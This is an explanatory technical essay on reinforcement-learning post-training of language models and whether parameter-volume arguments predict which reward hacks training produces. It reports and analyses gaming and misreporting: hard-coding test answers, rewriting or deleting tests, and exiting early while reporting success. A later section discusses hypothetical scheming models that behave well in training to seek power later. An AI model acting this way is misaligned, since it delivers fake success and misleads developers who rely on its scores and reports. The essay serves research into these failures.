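# Reinforcement learning post-training and the limits of parameter-volume arguments about reward hacking

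## Background on training, rewards and loopholes

Reinforcement learning post-training is a late stage in building a large language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a judge (often a computer program) scores each answer, and a training rule makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this process to improve models at mathematics, programming and work with software tools. One well-known failure is reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. Researchers use parameter-volume arguments to try to predict what a neural network will learn, by comparing how much of the network's space of possible settings would implement each candidate solution. These arguments are relevant to reinforcement learning when several kinds of answer earn the same score and someone wants to know which kind training will produce.

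### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and θ denotes the whole list. Each θ makes the network compute one function, which takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Many different values of θ can produce the same function. For example, swapping two internal units together with their connections changes θ but none of the outputs. Some functions have far more parameter settings that implement them than others do. The *volume* of a function is the probability that parameters drawn at random, usually from the distribution used to set the network's starting values, implement it.

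Training needs a measure of how badly the network is doing. This is the loss, a single number L(θ) that falls as performance on the data improves. Gradient descent lowers it by small steps. At each step the computer works out how a slight change in every parameter would affect the loss, then moves all of them a little way in the direction that reduces it:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient, the list of those sensitivities, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A training run takes many thousands of these steps, each usually on a small batch of data.

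The standard loss for a language model is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes this probability as the product of the model's probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. The loss grows as this probability falls toward zero.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining applies this loss to an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it continues the user's text instead of replying to it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may produce more quiz questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert gives a real example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained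 model from Meta, correctly completed a sentence about who was US president in 2006, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make this predictor behave usefully. Lambert divides it into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Preference fine-tuning adjusts it toward answers that people prefer, often using a second network that predicts their preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores the model's attempts with a program, such as a checker for mathematical answers. The proportions vary a lot between models. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe, from the research institute Ai2, used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, but only about ten thousand prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable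 rewards.

Here, "base model" means the model at the start of reinforcement learning, whatever training it has already had, although many practitioners use the term for the raw product of pretraining. In all of Verma's runs, for instance, the base model already follows instructions.

### Learning from stated answers and learning from scores

Instruction fine-tuning is a form of supervised learning, in which every training example includes the desired output, such as the label "cat" for an image or the answer to a question. The developers assemble the dataset before training starts, and nothing the network does during training changes it.

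More than one function can fit a fixed dataset. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes work by Zech and colleagues on networks that learned to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The networks had picked up on which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia cases, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Recognising the disease and recognising the hospital both help fit the training labels. Volume arguments developed around cases like this, where the data are fixed and the question is which of the fitting functions training will find.

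Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards rather than desired outputs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the general case as an agent interacting with an environment. The agent observes something, its policy chooses an action, and the environment responds. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat isn't told when to switch the heater on, so at first it flips the switch more or less at random. Over many episodes, it comes to favour the actions that earned reward.

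Lambert describes how this scheme applies to language models, with some changes. The policy is the model, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A whole response counts as one action, however many tokens it contains, and usually gets a single score, which is the reward. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy and then scored. When the model works as an agent with tools, a rollout can be a longer sequence of actions, such as opening files, running commands and editing code. Lambert also notes that the thermostat begins with a random policy, while reinforcement learning on a language model begins with a network that already has abilities and habits from pretraining.

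According to Verma, supervised fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of tokens someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the model's own. In supervised learning, a developer can include any response in the dataset, even one the model would almost never write. A response to which the model gives a probability of one in a million has a loss of about 13.8 (in natural logarithms), compared with about 1.6 for a response with probability 0.2. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write a response before it can be scored. Each update also changes the policy that produces the next batch, so the rollouts change during training.

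Scores alone carry less information than stated answers. Verma notes that if every rollout for a prompt gets the same score, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that cannot yet produce a well-formed attempt at a task scores zero on every rollout and learns nothing, which is a common reason for running supervised fine-tuning first.

### Loopholes and reward hacks

A reward has to come from a procedure that a computer or a person can carry out, and that procedure rarely matches the developers' aim exactly. In programming, for example, developers want code that works, but what they can easily check is whether it passes unit tests, short programs that call the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the score used in training the proxy reward and distinguish it from the true objective,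 which nobody can observe directly. They describe the proxy as a kind of compression, in which different behaviours end up with the same score. A checker that looks only at the final line of a proof, for instance, can give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated one.

A loophole is a way to earn the reward without doing the task the designers intended. A reward hack is a response or strategy that uses a loophole. The hack rate is the share of rollouts that contain a reward hack.

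Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment that makes these definitions exact. The model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It works on two files, one containing the problem and the other the test. It can find a correct expression, change the numbers or the target to make the problem trivial, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Khalifa and colleagues count a rollout as a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. They compute the true reward from the original problem and withhold it from training.

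This definition misses one kind of case. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) also counts a rollout as a hack when the model solves the problem correctly but also supplies a rigged test of its own. Such a response uses the loophole even though it gives the developers working code. Hack rates from different experiments therefore don't always measure exactly the same thing.

Deng and colleagues used programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and left one of two loopholes open. In one version, the prompt shows some example tests, which a program can pass by hard-coding, or returning the expected answers without computing anything. One response to a problem about colouring a grid returned 580,986 for a five-by-five grid, fixed answers for two smaller grids, and 0 for everything else. In the other version, the prompt mentions a test function without showing it, so the model can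 write its own, which the scoring program then runs. Code gets half a point for compiling and three more for passing either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposes, so the reward doesn't distinguish between honest and dishonest success.

Larger software tasks have the same structure. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) covers environments built from public code repositories, where the model must fix a reported bug and hidden tests check the result. Known hacks include deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and making the program exit early and report success. Training strengthens any behaviour that satisfies the reward, just as it would a real fix.

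Reward hacks also occur outside code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model kept adding disclaimers to its answers, which satisfied a reward meant to encourage honesty.

### A running example

A small invented example will help keep the later arguments concrete. The prompt asks for a function that counts the prime numbers below n. A test file, which the model can read and edit, checks that the function returns 4 for n = 10, 8 for n = 20 and 25 for n = 100. The reward is 1 if the test file reports success and 0 otherwise. In this example, the base model's responses fall into four groups.

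| What the response does | Probability | Expected number in a million rollouts | Reward | Intended task done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an honest solution | 0.2 | 200,000 | 1 | Yes |
| Hard-codes the three visible answers | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | No |
| Edits the test so that it always passes | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Fails in some other way | 0.789999 | 789,999 | 0 | No |

Each group contains many different texts. Correct prime counters can use different variable names and algorithms, and 0.2 is the sum of their probabilities. The figures describe the base model on this one prompt. They will differ on other prompts and change as soon as training starts.

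The average reward at the start is about 0.21. The hack rate is about 0.01, nearly all hard-coding, so roughly one in 21 successful rollouts is a hack. Someone who watched only the reward would count these hacks as successes and see a 21% success rate.

### Which quantity predicts the outcome

Suppose the average reward climbs toward 1 during training. The final model might solve such problems honestly, hard-code the answers, edit the test, or do some mixture of these. The reward is the same in every case, so we can't use it to tell which the model is doing.

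Either parameter volume or sampling probability might instead predict which of the three rewarded behaviours training produces: solving the problem, hard-coding, or editing the test. A behaviour's volume is how much of parameter space implements a policy that reliably produces it. Its sampling probability is how often the model produces it when generating its own training data. These can easily give opposite rankings. A policy that always edits the test needs one trick that works on every prompt, while a policy that always solves the problem needs programming skill. If simpler policies fill more of parameter space, as volume arguments usually suppose, then test-editing may well have the largest volume of the three. But it has the lowest sampling probability, with hard-coding 10,000 times as likely and honest solutions 200,000 times as likely.

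Developers often have to train with some loopholes still open. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and Deng and colleagues doubt that anyone can find and fix every loophole in advance. A developer who wants to predict which hacks a model will learn in training has to decide whether to study the network's parameter space or to sample from the base model and count how often each hack appears.

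## The volume argument and its fixed dataset

A developer who studies parameter space still needs a way to predict the outcome of training from volumes. The usual method comes from research on why neural networks generalise, meaning why they do well on examples outside their training data. A large network has enough parameters to memorise its training set and give nonsense answers everywhere else, yet ordinary training seldom produces such a network. According to one explanation, among the functions that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of parameter space than those that don't, so training will probably end on one that generalises.

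### From parameters to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, gave this idea a mathematical form. The parameter-function map is the rule that takes each parameter setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with it. The prior probability of a function f is its volume under the initialisation distribution:

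P(f) = Pr(f_θ = f), for θ drawn from the initialisation distribution

A training set S then rules some functions out. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, use the simplest version, in which a function either reproduces every label in S or fails. The posterior P_B(f|S) is zero for every function that fails. For the others it is

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. This is what you would get by drawing parameters at random, throwing away every draw that gets a training example wrong, and recording which functions remain. Researchers sometimes use this procedure as a (very slow) training method, under the name Guess and Check.

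Suppose exactly two functions fit S, with volumes 10^-6 and 10^-9. Then P(S) is 1.001 × 10^-6, and the posterior probabilities are about 0.999 for the first function and 0.001 for the second. Because both fit the data perfectly, the odds of 1,000 to 1 come entirely from the volumes. Guess and Check would need about a million draws to find a function that fits S.

Volumes can easily differ by this much. If one solution is twice as flat as another along every parameter, each parameter can move twice as far before performance suffers. In a network with N parameters, the flatter solution's region is therefore 2^N times as large, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. For N = 100, that is already a factor of about 10^30.

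### The measurements of 2018 and 2020

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) directly on a tiny network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The 128 possible inputs allow 2^128 functions (about 3.4 × 10^38), and the network could express nearly all of them. The researchers drew up to 10^10 random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. A function's frequency was roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank by frequency. If this holds for all 2^128 functions, P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10^10 draws provide little information about functions with probabilities far below 10^-10.

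The common functions were also simple, in the sense that their lists of outputs compressed well. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network's map but not on f. A function that needs a long description can't have a large volume. The bound allows simple functions to have small volumes, although the theory suggests that randomly drawn functions will usually lie close to the bound.

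To get from volumes to generalisation, they needed an assumption about training. The paper assumes informally that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual batch-by-batch training method, "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". Under that assumption, a theorem limits the error rate ε on new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

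With 10,000 training examples, δ = 0.01, and a total volume of 10^-400 for the functions that fit, the right-hand side is about 0.094, which puts the error rate below 9%. So the guarantee is useful even when the fitting functions occupy a tiny part of parameter space, provided that training samples by volume.

Mingard and colleagues tested that assumption two years later. They compared P_B(f|S) with P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD arrives at f when it starts from random parameters and stops as soon as it fits the whole training set. Their main experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the labels reduced to even or odd. They trained on 10,000 images, tested on 100, and counted two networks as the same function if they labeled those 100 test images identically. That leaves 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) functions that fit the training set. They trained a network with two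 hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times from different random starts.

Guess and Check was infeasible here because almost no random draw fits 10,000 labels. Instead, they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches randomly initialised networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers, and drew a million functions from it.

The SGD and posterior probabilities agreed closely, typically differing by less than a factor of ten for the most frequent functions. The 913 functions found in both samples made up 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each case. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

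Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for images of clothing, film reviews and a small set of ionosphere measurements, with several network types and variants of SGD. The match was looser in experiments with cross-entropy loss, possibly because estimating the posterior there required a further approximation. They concluded that the posterior explains most of what SGD finds and that settings such as batch size make smaller differences.

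### Four premises

These studies contain an argument that someone could try to apply to other kinds of training. It has four premises:

1. The data do not depend on the parameters that training is adjusting.
2. We can score every function on the data, whether or not training has ever produced it.
3. The initialisation distribution is the right measure of volume.
4. Training finds functions about as often as the posterior predicts.

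If all four hold, comparing the volumes of the functions that fit the data tells us roughly how often training will find each one.

Supervised learning on a fixed dataset satisfies the first two premises almost automatically. Anyone can check any proposed labelling of the MNIST images against the true labels. Mingard and colleagues relied on this when they randomly flipped some of the correct test labels and estimated the posterior probability of each resulting function. Many of these functions were far too improbable to turn up in a million training runs, but each still had a well-defined score and posterior probability. Reinforcement learning breaks the premise of independent data because the policy generates its own batches. Whether a different posterior could serve the same purpose is a separate question.

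Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that some regions of equivalent networks have infinite volume under a uniform measure. In one dataset of digits, for example, several pixels are blank in every validation image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the network's behaviour on those images. Measuring volume by probability under the initialisation distribution avoids this problem because the total probability is 1. The distribution's exact shape may not matter much, since Valle Pérez and colleagues got almost the same frequencies from Gaussian and uniform distributions.

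Most of the disagreement is over whether training matches the posterior, a premise that needs to be tested by experiment. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version, in which training samples exactly from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. A variant of gradient descent with added random noise would do so in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. They endorse a weaker version, in which training reaches each basin roughly in proportion to its volume, even if it favours some points within the basin over others. A basin is the whole region of parameter space from which training leads to a given low-loss area.

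### Tests since 2024

Peleg and Hein compared SGD with Guess and Check in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). Guess and Check accepts only networks with zero training error, so their average test error estimates how well a typical network that fits the training data generalises. SGD did better, and the difference must come from the optimiser. However, Guess and Check is so slow that the experiments used two classes and at most 32 training examples.

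Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, got the opposite result with a different method. They used simulation techniques from molecular physics to estimate how much of parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance on four machine-learning tasks. At low training loss, the highest-volume states generally did better on test data than the networks SGD found. The journal version (2026) reports a larger advantage in narrower networks.

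This supports the idea that volume favours good generalisation. It doesn't quite support the claim that SGD samples by volume, because SGD should then have done no better and no worse than the typical network that fits the training data.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the conflict came from the amount of training data. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting weight settings. Even the smallest network had 75,958 weights, which gives far too many settings to count one by one. Their algorithm instead takes a random walk through the settings and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. From the corrections needed to keep the visits even, they could work out how many settings have each combination. One run took 645 hours.

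The table shows test accuracy for their basic network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. "Random sampling" means the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
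| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

With 30 images, gradient descent found networks much better than the typical network that fits the data. This advantage shrank as the data grew, except for a deeper network on MNIST, where it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. At 600 images, gradient descent was still 5.4 to 13.5 points ahead across all the networks and both datasets.

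I think this trend is compatible with the 2020 results, which used 10,000 training images, but doesn't reproduce them. Pakman and colleagues compare accuracies, and two methods can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Mingard and colleagues compared the frequencies of individual functions, a much more demanding test, but relied on an approximation for very wide networks.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model that theorists often use in place of a full network, Guess and Check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases. But Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling did better in their wider networks. The effect of architecture therefore seems to depend on the networks and data, and it is an open question whether any of these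 small-network results hold for large language models.

### Counting solutions and weighing them

People have used arguments of this kind to reach opposite conclusions about AI. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses one that starts from the number of bad solutions. It concerns schemers, models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as getting the coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, provided that scoring well now helps it later. There are then "more" schemers than non-schemers among the high scorers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

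The same reasoning applies to loopholes. The three tests in the prime-counting example can be treated as a fixed training set. Of all the functions that take a whole number from 1 to 100 and return one from 0 to 25, about 1.8 × 10^137 pass all three tests, and only one of those counts the primes correctly for every input. By this count alone, a correct prime counter looks extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith doubts the strict form of the argument because it treats SGD as equally likely to select any individual model. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio may not help much. Even enormous ratios may matter little. If there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome the ratio.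 Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack both versions with a parody in which the same reasoning wrongly predicts that training will produce overfitting. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are more ways to overfit than to generalise, which requires a fairly specific function. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems and generalised to new ones. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions fit those 992 problems, and the share of them that gets even half of the other answers right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

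Networks can overfit. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which researchers deliberately rewarded poor performance on held-out data. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on the test set, and they were often close in parameter space to the good networks that SGD finds.

The MNIST experiment directly tests the counting argument. More than half of the 2^100 possible functions make between 47 and 53 errors on the 100 test images, and only about 10^-23 percent make three or fewer. If SGD sampled uniformly from these functions, its error rate would be near 50%, but it averaged 1.88%.

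Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favour one. Volume reasoning can replace that rule with P(f), which gives different functions very different weights. This uses the volume argument in the opposite way, to explain why training usually gives sensible results. Scherlis and Belrose defend this use by arguing that network architectures give simple functions more volume and that training responds to those differences. They also found that networks that generalise badly occupy smaller regions of parameter space.

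Defenders of counting arguments accepted part of this criticism. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that the count should cover programs or parameter settings instead of functions. A simple program leaves more of its bits free to take any value, so a proper count already favours simple solutions and doesn't predict overfitting. He said that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do this count effectively.

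That reply seems right to me about overfitting, but it doesn't settle the question about loopholes. A simple solution can be a bad one, like the policy that always edits the test file. Evidence that volume favours correct labels for handwritten digits doesn't show whether that policy has more volume than one that solves the problems.

### The path of training and the choice of measure

Carlsmith raised a different limitation in a reply to Belrose and Pope. Counting and simplicity arguments are both comparisons of finished models, and they rely on the assumption that we can ignore the path SGD takes to reach those models. Some other arguments for scheming don't rely on this assumption, such as one based on which high-reward goal is nearest to the goals a model already has.

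The two-function example shows why the path could matter. The posterior favours the function with volume 10^-6 by 1,000 to 1. But if the loss slopes down towards the other function from most random starting points, SGD will usually find that function despite its smaller volume, and the posterior will predict the wrong outcome. Training matches the posterior only if such effects are small or roughly cancel out across starting points. Mingard and colleagues' million runs are evidence that training does match the posterior in their setting, and the remaining gaps in Pakman and colleagues' results are evidence that the match is only approximate in theirs.

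Carlsmith also defended the hazy argument against the parody. He argued that it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had seen how neural networks behave. The discovery that networks generalise is evidence about what SGD favours, but someone still has to explain why the same preference would rule out schemers.

Another objection concerns the choice of measure and comes from Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle in probability. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

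- If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the opposite third of the circle.
- If we choose a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. The point has to lie in the inner half of the radius.
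- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. The midpoint has to fall inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Each method treats some quantity as uniformly random, and "at random" doesn't specify which one. Belrose and Pope mention the paradox in a footnote, and in May 2026 it became the centre of an online debate about counting arguments. The critic argued that a uniform distribution over an AI's possible goals is one choice among many, and that describing the same systems another way could give a very different share of dangerous ones.

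One reply was that almost any reasonable measure gives friendly goals a tiny share unless someone builds a preference for them into the measure. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection. Another reply was that real training has a definite space of possibilities, such as all the ways to fill in a network's weights at a fixed numerical precision. The critic answered that perhaps only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces animals with legs all the time. Knowing the space isn't enough without knowing how the selection process moves through it. The critic accepted that counting arguments can provide some evidence, but less the more they differ from how developers actually train these systems.

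Bertrand's paradox is a much weaker objection to the volume argument for supervised learning than to a count of goals. When a network starts from random weights, the developer's code draws them from a particular distribution, so there is a good reason to measure volume using that distribution. Reinforcement learning post-training starts from a base model instead, and measuring volumes around its weights requires a new choice of distribution.

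## How a policy gradient makes its own training data

Choosing a distribution around the base model's weights would not be enough to extend the volume argument to reinforcement learning. Two of the argument's four premises are that the data do not depend on the parameters being trained and that we can score every function on the data. A policy gradient, the usual kind of training rule for reinforcement learning on language models, violates both, and its formula shows why.

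### The score-function gradient

Take a single prompt. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives the response y, and let r(y) be the reward for that response. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. There are far too many to list, so training needs a way to estimate the gradient of J from a few of them. Only π_θ depends on the parameters, because the scoring program stays the same when the model changes. The gradient is therefore Σ r(y) ∇π_θ(y). By ordinary calculus, ∇ log π_θ(y) equals ∇π_θ(y) divided by π_θ(y), which lets us rewrite the sum as

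∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)

This is an average over the model's own responses. We can estimate it by sampling G rollouts, multiplying each one's reward by ∇ log π_θ(y), and taking the mean. Statisticians call ∇ log π_θ(y) the score function. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams introduced in 1992, uses this estimate directly.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that a policy gradient update looks like a supervised update along ∇ log π_θ(y), except that the model generates y.

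The premise that the training data is independent of the parameters therefore fails. Two runs that start from different parameters, or diverge early, train on different data from then on.

The premise about scoring fails because a batch has rewards only for the responses in it. In the prime-counting example, a policy that always edits the test file would have an average reward of 1. But if a batch of 16 rollouts contains only honest solutions and failures, none of the update's 16 terms involves editing the test, so the update would be the same if test-editing earned a reward of 0. Importance weighting can use the same rollouts to estimate how a different policy would score, but it cannot reweight a response that is missing from them. In the MNIST experiment, by contrast, the researchers could score labellings that no training run had produced.

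A response that isn't sampled can still gain or lose probability because probabilities have to add up to 1, but that change doesn't depend on the reward the response would have earned.

### Rewards relative to the group

Most current methods first subtract a baseline from the rewards, which usually makes the updates less noisy without biasing the gradient estimate. The average of ∇ log π_θ(y) over the model's own responses is the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so this gradient is zero, and subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged.

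Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, takes its baseline from the batch. It samples G rollouts for the same prompt and replaces each reward r_i with an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed, even if some of them are hacks. In the running example, 79% of responses fail, so a group of eight gives no signal about 15% of the time.

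If only one of G rollouts succeeds, its advantage is √(G − 1), or about 3.9 for a group of 16. So a rare hack is reinforced most strongly on prompts where every other rollout fails. The reinforcement is weaker when honest solutions also succeed. In a group of 16 with one hack and two honest solutions, all three have an advantage of about 2.1.

Some methods also learn from groups with equal rewards. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) tests weightings that emphasize hard prompts. One of them divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation and gives every failure an advantage of −1, even when the whole group fails. On arithmetic puzzles that the base model solved about 2.5% of the time, this method reached about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO. Training on a group of failures makes those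 responses less likely, but it doesn't show which unsampled response would have worked.

### A loophole that starts out rare

The gradient formula also determines how fast a loophole can spread. In a simple case, a model has only two responses to a prompt, a loophole that earns a reward of 1 and a failure that earns 0. The loophole's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single adjustable number called a logit.

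Here the average reward is just p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Suppose training follows this exact gradient in very small steps, as if it had unlimited rollouts. A change in θ changes p by another factor of p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. If the loophole starts at probability p₀, the time it takes to reach 1/2 is

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

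For a rare loophole, the first term is much the largest, so T is roughly 1/p₀.

Now suppose a developer puts the loophole in a supervised dataset instead. The slope of ln p is 1 − p, which gives dp/dt = p(1 − p)². One factor of p has gone, because the loophole appears in every batch however rarely the model would write it. The time to reach 1/2 becomes

T = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) + 2 − 1/(1 − p₀)

which is roughly ln(1/p₀).

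With unlimited samples, GRPO lies between these two cases. It divides by the reward's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which gives a time of about 2/√p₀.

| Training rule | Speed of the logit | Time to reach 1/2 from 0.01 | Time to reach 1/2 from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy gradient | p(1 − p) | 108 | 1,000,027 |
| Policy gradient divided by the standard deviation | √(p(1 − p)) | 19.7 | 2,000 |
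| Supervised training on the loophole | 1 − p | 5.6 | 14.8 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, supervised training would take about 148 steps to make a one-in-a-million loophole the model's usual response. The exact policy gradient would take about ten million steps, half of them to raise the loophole's probability from one in a million to two in a million.

Published theory gives the same rates. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, analysed a simple classifier that initially gives the right label a low probability. They proved that reinforcement learning needs time of at least order 1/s² to classify the example correctly, where s is the reward's initial standard deviation, while supervised training needs at most order ln(1/s). In the two-response model, s² is p₀(1 − p₀), so these bounds become 1/p₀ and ln(1/p₀), up to constant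 factors.

They also tested this on small image and text classifiers, which had few enough labels that the exact gradient could be computed. On examples where the model had learned to spread its probability over wrong labels, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly. Since the gradients were exact, a lack of exploration can't explain the difference.

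Davis and Recht derive the other comparison in the table. They show that with 0/1 rewards, REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on the success probability p, and GRPO does so on approximately 2 arcsin(√p). Rejection sampling, which trains only on the successful responses and averages over them, does so on approximately log p. The three speeds in the table are the slopes of these functions with respect to θ.

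*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger-scale test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. REINFORCE started with a low success rate and made no meaningful progress, even with many samples per image, while ordinary supervised training improved steadily. The paper's own method, a form of rejection sampling, performed nearly as well as supervised training when it had enough rollouts.

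Getting enough rollouts is hard when a response is very rare. The paper shows that with N rollouts per prompt, the method multiplies the plain policy gradient by (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which is at most N. With 16 rollouts, a one-in-a-million loophole would therefore take a time of about 62,500 to reach a probability of 1/2, compared with 14.8 for supervised training. For GRPO, the speed for a rare loophole, averaged over the groups of 16 it might draw, is only √15 times that of the plain gradient, and the time rises from 2,000 to about 258,000. With small groups, both methods therefore again take time proportional to 1/p₀. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a similar inverse dependence for the number of reward checks in a simplified language model.

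If the model has exactly zero probability of using the loophole, the loophole never spreads. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes this as a barrier to what reinforcement learning can create. Language models turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs an exact zero, so the obstacle in practice is how long a rare response takes to spread.

### Two ways to earn the same reward

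The two-response model has only one way to succeed. The running example has three, and they compete. Suppose each of the four groups of responses (honest solutions, hard-coding, test-editing and failures) has its own logit θ_i, and its probability p_i is e^(θ_i) divided by the sum of all four exponentials. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient for this kind of model:

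dθ_i/dt = p_i (r_i − J)

A logit rises if its response earns more than the average reward, J, at a speed proportional to how often the model already gives that response. At the start, J is about 0.21. The honest logit rises at a speed of 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.158 and the hard-coding logit at 0.0079, although both kinds of response earn full reward. The test-editing logit rises at less than 0.000001.

A short calculation shows where this leads. Write z_i for e^(θ_i) and Z for the sum of all the z_i. For any response with a reward of 1,

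d(1/z_i)/dt = −(1 − J)/Z

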